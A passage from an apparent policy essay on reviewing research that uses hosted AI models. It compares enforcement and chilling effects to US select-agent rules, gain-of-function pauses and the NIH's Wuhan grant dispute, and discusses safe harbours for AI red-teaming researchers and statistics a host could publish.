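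A host that doesn't explain its findings avoids teaching attackers how it caught them, but honest researchers can then lose months of work to an error they can't correct. The host can avoid most of this conflict by telling researchers which rule was broken and which jobs broke it, while keeping its alarm scores private. Keller, for instance, should receive a list of his nerve-agent jobs and the line in his plan that they exceeded, so that he can show the host his new assignment, if he has one.

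NIH's handling of the Wuhan grant shows how not to impose a penalty. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020 "for convenience", which the HHS Office of Inspector General found was not a valid reason under federal rules. In its letter, NIH didn't tell EcoHealth that it could appeal or to whom, and didn't invite it to submit evidence. EcoHealth appealed anyway. In July NIH withdrew the termination and suspended the grant in the same letter, and the two sides corresponded about the suspension for more than two years. In August 2022 NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share and moved to require site inspections and progress reports every six months for the organisations EcoHealth paid. NIH may well have had good grounds for acting, but a proper letter could have narrowed the dispute that took up much of that time.

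A host should be able to suspend an account on reasonable suspicion, because suspension delays an honest user by a few days. Closing an account can wreck a thesis, particularly if the host also tells the user's employer or other hosts. Before closing one, the host should therefore give the user a written reason and a chance to reply, and someone who didn't order the suspension should make the decision. As with refused proposals, the final appeal should go to a person the provider doesn't employ.

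### Incident reports

Researchers will sometimes notice a problem before the host does. A team studying bias may find that its retrained model now answers questions about poisons, and it will be reluctant to tell the host if the usual response is a ban. A prompt report of an honest accident should therefore lead to a repair and no penalty, while hiding one should count heavily against the team.

Biologists' employers already have to report accidents under NIH's current rules. They must report significant problems within 30 days and some exposures immediately, and the public can request the reports. The quarrel over "immediate notification" showed why such rules should be explicit. A draft policy from August 2026 would specify more of what must be reported, including every incident in laboratories at the two highest levels of containment, and would add a standard form.

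A host could start with a short list of incidents to report: an altered model leaves the host's systems without approval, a project exceeds its limit, or someone opens a sealed log without permission. Staff would tell the model's developer within 24 hours and publish a summary once any weakness was fixed. The host could publish its enforcement figures in the same place, including how many accounts it closed, how many users appealed and how many regained access.

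## Measuring what review costs research

Closed accounts and appeals are easy to count because each one leaves a record. Most of the direct burdens of review, such as the weeks a team waits, the hours it spends on forms and the projects a host refuses, also leave records. Review can also have a chilling effect, in which people drop, delay or never propose legitimate research because of the review or their fear of it. This effect is harder to measure, partly because a host has no record of applications it never received.

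In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) asked researchers, biosafety staff and companies how the American rules on select agents and dual-use research had burdened them. They complained of expense, delay and frustration, and described less direct losses, including institutions that had given up select-agent research altogether. The study found some figures for the money and time spent on compliance but few or none for the indirect losses, and its sample was too small to show how common those losses were.

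Berger and colleagues recommend counting the time spent on every proposal reviewed, including those found to be outside the policy. Those proposals could account for most of the time teams spend on a host's review. Suppose 500 teams each spend two hours on a one-page form, and 50 of them then spend ten hours each on a full application. The other 450 teams, whose projects never needed a full review, account for 900 of the 1,500 hours.

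| Cost | What could show it | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Dates of the application, the decision and the first job | Teams may have other work to do while they wait |
| Paperwork | A short survey of applicants | People who resent forms may overstate the hours |
| Refusals | The host's record of decisions | Some refusals are correct |
| Projects dropped during review | Withdrawals, with reasons | Plans change for other reasons |
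| Projects never proposed | Changes in what people apply to study, compared with a similar host that doesn't review | Researchers' interests change too |

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

Congress tightened the rules on select agents after the anthrax letters. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that complying with the rules would cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Those sums did not account for any research that the rules slowed or prevented.

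In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for that loss in the published literature. They divided the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola by the US research funding awarded for each, before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Decline | Decline relative to *Klebsiella* |
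|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

The last column divides each decline by the decline for *Klebsiella*, which removes the effect of anything that made research on all three more expensive. The anthrax figure is still rough, since an average reported as 3 could be from 2.5 to 3.5. This rounding alone would put the extra decline between 3.2-fold and 4.4-fold.

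Funding per anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. If it had risen only as fast as funding per *Klebsiella* paper, it would have reached about $90,000. That leaves about $243,000 per anthrax paper unexplained, and the same calculation gives about $57,000 per Ebola paper.

The rules can't be blamed for all of this. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse is not a neutral critic, having worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee behind the first version of the rules, but the objections are good. The comparison with *Klebsiella* probably controls for the salary change,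 which would have affected everyone, but not for a shift towards expensive animal experiments, which may have happened only for anthrax and Ebola.

Funding also rose after the 2001 attacks, and new money can take years to produce papers. According to *NEWS SCAN* (2010), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't match funding to particular papers. The extra decline for anthrax is large enough that the rules probably contributed to it. These other changes could plausibly explain all of the extra decline for Ebola.

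More papers on the two pathogens appeared each year after 2002, more people wrote them, and more organisations took part. Dias and colleagues had expected the work to become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't. Because government spending had risen so much, the number of papers alone would have suggested that the rules did no damage.

Authors also left the field faster than before, which didn't happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Paperwork may have driven some of them out, though Morse suggests that those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees.

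The result that looks most like a chilling effect is that joint papers between American and foreign authors became less common in the part of anthrax research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Rules about possession should have affected that part least. Perhaps foreign laboratories had decided that anything to do with American anthrax research was too much trouble. But this is one of several comparisons, and the result may be due to chance. Grant's news article about the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reported that foreign collaboration on Ebola had suffered too, but the study found that it had grown.

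### What the researchers reported

In interviews, some researchers told Dias's team that paperwork had doubled the time their projects took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that getting clearance for the most secure laboratory had taken about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months before they could start training in a less secure one. Hensley had also waited nine months for a sample, held in Germany, of a virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army had its own rules on top of the federal ones, so her delays were probably longer than most scientists faced.

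Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which over 20 per cent of select-agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40 per cent said they had to spend research money on security. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, yet many worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. So a provider shouldn't take general support for review as evidence that nobody is avoiding it.

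Some losses are permanent. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* describes Galgiani, a microbiologist who used patient samples to study the fungal disease valley fever. The laboratories that had supplied him found the new rules so burdensome that they were destroying the samples instead of sending them. The fungus doesn't appear on the select-agent list that Morse printed in 2015, but removing it from the list couldn't restore the destroyed samples.

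Comparing countries would be a better test than comparing pathogens. Morse notes that Germany passed no new biosecurity law in response to the 2001 anthrax attacks and relied on its existing safety rules. France, by contrast, adopted rules that *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* counts among the world's strictest, along with those of Canada and Singapore. If anthrax research became much more expensive in France and the United States but not in Germany, the price of laboratory animals would be unlikely to explain the difference.

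### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

A pause has a known start and end, so its costs should be easier to see than those of a permanent rule. After the dispute over the ferret papers, 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. According to Epstein, they ended it a year later.

The government's own pause on funding similar work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses began in October 2014 and lasted longer. The head of an agency could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. As Epstein explains, "urgently" excluded necessary research that could wait for the new policy. That policy did not come until December 2017.

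When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told *The New York Times* that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on the MERS coronavirus. The two bird flu projects that HHS eventually approved didn't reach its reviewers until 2018, more than three years after the pause began.

These figures cover only projects that already had funding. They don't show how many virologists spent those three years applying for grants on something else. A doctoral student who started in 2014 had good reason to avoid a subject that the government might not fund again before graduation.

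### The suspensions since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Science*, reports that 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025 would stay suspended under the July 2026 policy. About half involved tuberculosis. NIH had since suspended at least several more studies. No later announcement seems to have lifted any of these suspensions.

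Tuberculosis dominates the list of suspended projects, even though scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. NIH had some basis for looking at these projects, since an antibiotic-resistant strain would be serious and resistance to treatment is one of the seven effects in the policy. Scientists were puzzled by the suspension of other projects that studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

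A host with a broad trigger for review would have the same trouble with the linguists who use its service. It could let low-risk work continue while it asked questions, and hold only the jobs that might produce something dangerous. NIH instead stopped the projects before it had a procedure for letting them resume.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the government intends the policy to chill all research into infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology fears that broad reporting duties and harsh penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead. The society could be expected to object because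 it represents the people the policy regulates, but it also knows better than most which research they are likely to avoid.

HHS praised the policy, and Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work. This is an improvement, and NIH's handling of the Wuhan grant shows why someone might want it. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes one favourable practitioner, a surgical care consultant who welcomed the policy's emphasis on oversight and transparency. Another consultant, Brenna Doran, asked which gap the new board would fill and who would choose its members.

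Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, is perhaps the most useful witness because he has long wanted tighter control of this research. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he warned, in a remark reprinted by SEJ, that the ways of carrying out the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He and Gronvall both expect the uncertainty to hold back studies that carry almost no risk.

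These are predictions, and the policy is too new for anyone to check them. If Lipsitch and Gronvall are right, though, much of the damage will come from doubt about which projects the policy covers. A provider can reduce that doubt with little effort by answering questions about borderline projects before anyone applies.

### Safe harbours for AI researchers

The evidence that AI companies' rules deter safety researchers comes mostly from the researchers' own reports. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and others published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They argued that companies' terms of service discourage good-faith testing, because testers often have to make a model do what the terms forbid. Some researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them.

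The group asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing weaknesses. A technical safe harbour protects those researchers from losing their accounts. The technical one is harder to provide because it is hard to distinguish researchers from attackers automatically. The group suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

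The proposal drew on its authors' experience, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome. They didn't measure how many projects fear had stopped, but the complaint is still believable, given how few developers explained their enforcement decisions in the 2023 survey that Klyman used.

Since then, companies have mostly offered permission to people they have approved. The cybersecurity programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI work this way, and Thinking Machines Lab is willing to agree written exceptions to its usage policy. These arrangements remove the fear of a ban for those who are approved. A safe harbour would go further by protecting anyone who followed published conditions, including a student no company had heard of.

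A host of model internals could promise, in a few sentences, not to close an account or complain to an employer merely because an experiment weakened a model's refusals, as long as the team had described its work truthfully, kept altered models on the host's servers and reported unexpected results. Attackers would gain little from this, since the promise wouldn't cover anyone who lied. But it would bind only the host. If NDIF offered Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, for example, it couldn't waive the developer's ban on removing safeguards to produce prohibited content, so a cautious researcher would want the developer's agreement too.

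### When deterrence is the purpose

Defenders of review can reply that it is supposed to deter some people. If a team reads the form, realises that its plan would give attackers a working tool and chooses a safer experiment, the host receives one fewer application because review has worked as intended. A fall in applications therefore isn't a harm in itself.

Discouraging applications is useful when the experiments are dangerous and harmful when they aren't, so a host should look at which applications disappear. Suppose it used to receive 100 plans a year to study refusal and 100 to study grammar and tone. After it introduces review, it receives 70 refusal plans and 85 grammar and tone plans, while a similar host without review sees no change. The 15 missing grammar and tone projects are a loss, because nobody needed to deter them. If the nuisance of applying put off refusal researchers at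 the same rate, it explains 15 of the 30 missing refusal projects. The other 15 might be dangerous plans that people decided against, or useful ones that they were afraid to submit. To find out, the host would have to ask researchers, preferably through somebody who could promise them anonymity.

### Figures a provider could publish

Most of the evidence costs little to collect because the host already has it. An invented year at one host might look like this:

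| | Large universities | Small institutions | No institution | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 80 | 40 | 320 |
| Withdrawn before a decision | 10 | 12 | 12 | 34 |
| Median wait | 6 days | 13 days | 21 days | 8 days |
| Refused | 10 | 8 | 7 | 25 |
| Appeals | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Reversed on appeal | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The last column shows that about 11 per cent of applicants withdrew and the host refused 9 per cent of the rest. But withdrawals rise from 5 per cent at large universities to 30 per cent among people with no institution, who also wait more than three times as long. The host should find out whether they withdraw because of the wait. It should also publish how long the slowest tenth of applicants waited, since a few people could wait for months even when the median is eight days.

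Seven successful appeals out of ten suggest that the first reviewers refuse too readily, although people probably appeal only when they have a strong case. Ten appeals are too few to draw conclusions from, so the host should combine several years of data, which would also make it harder for readers to work out who appealed.

None of these figures covers people who never applied, but a host could run an experiment to estimate how many people the application form puts off. A host with 1,000 regular users could tell a random half that they can start low-risk projects without filling in a form for the next year, while automated screening continues for everyone. If 50 per cent of the exempt users start a project and only 43 per cent of the others do, the form has probably put some people off. The gap of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6, so the true effect could be from 1 to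 13 points. A host with only 100 users would learn almost nothing from this experiment and would learn more by telephoning them.
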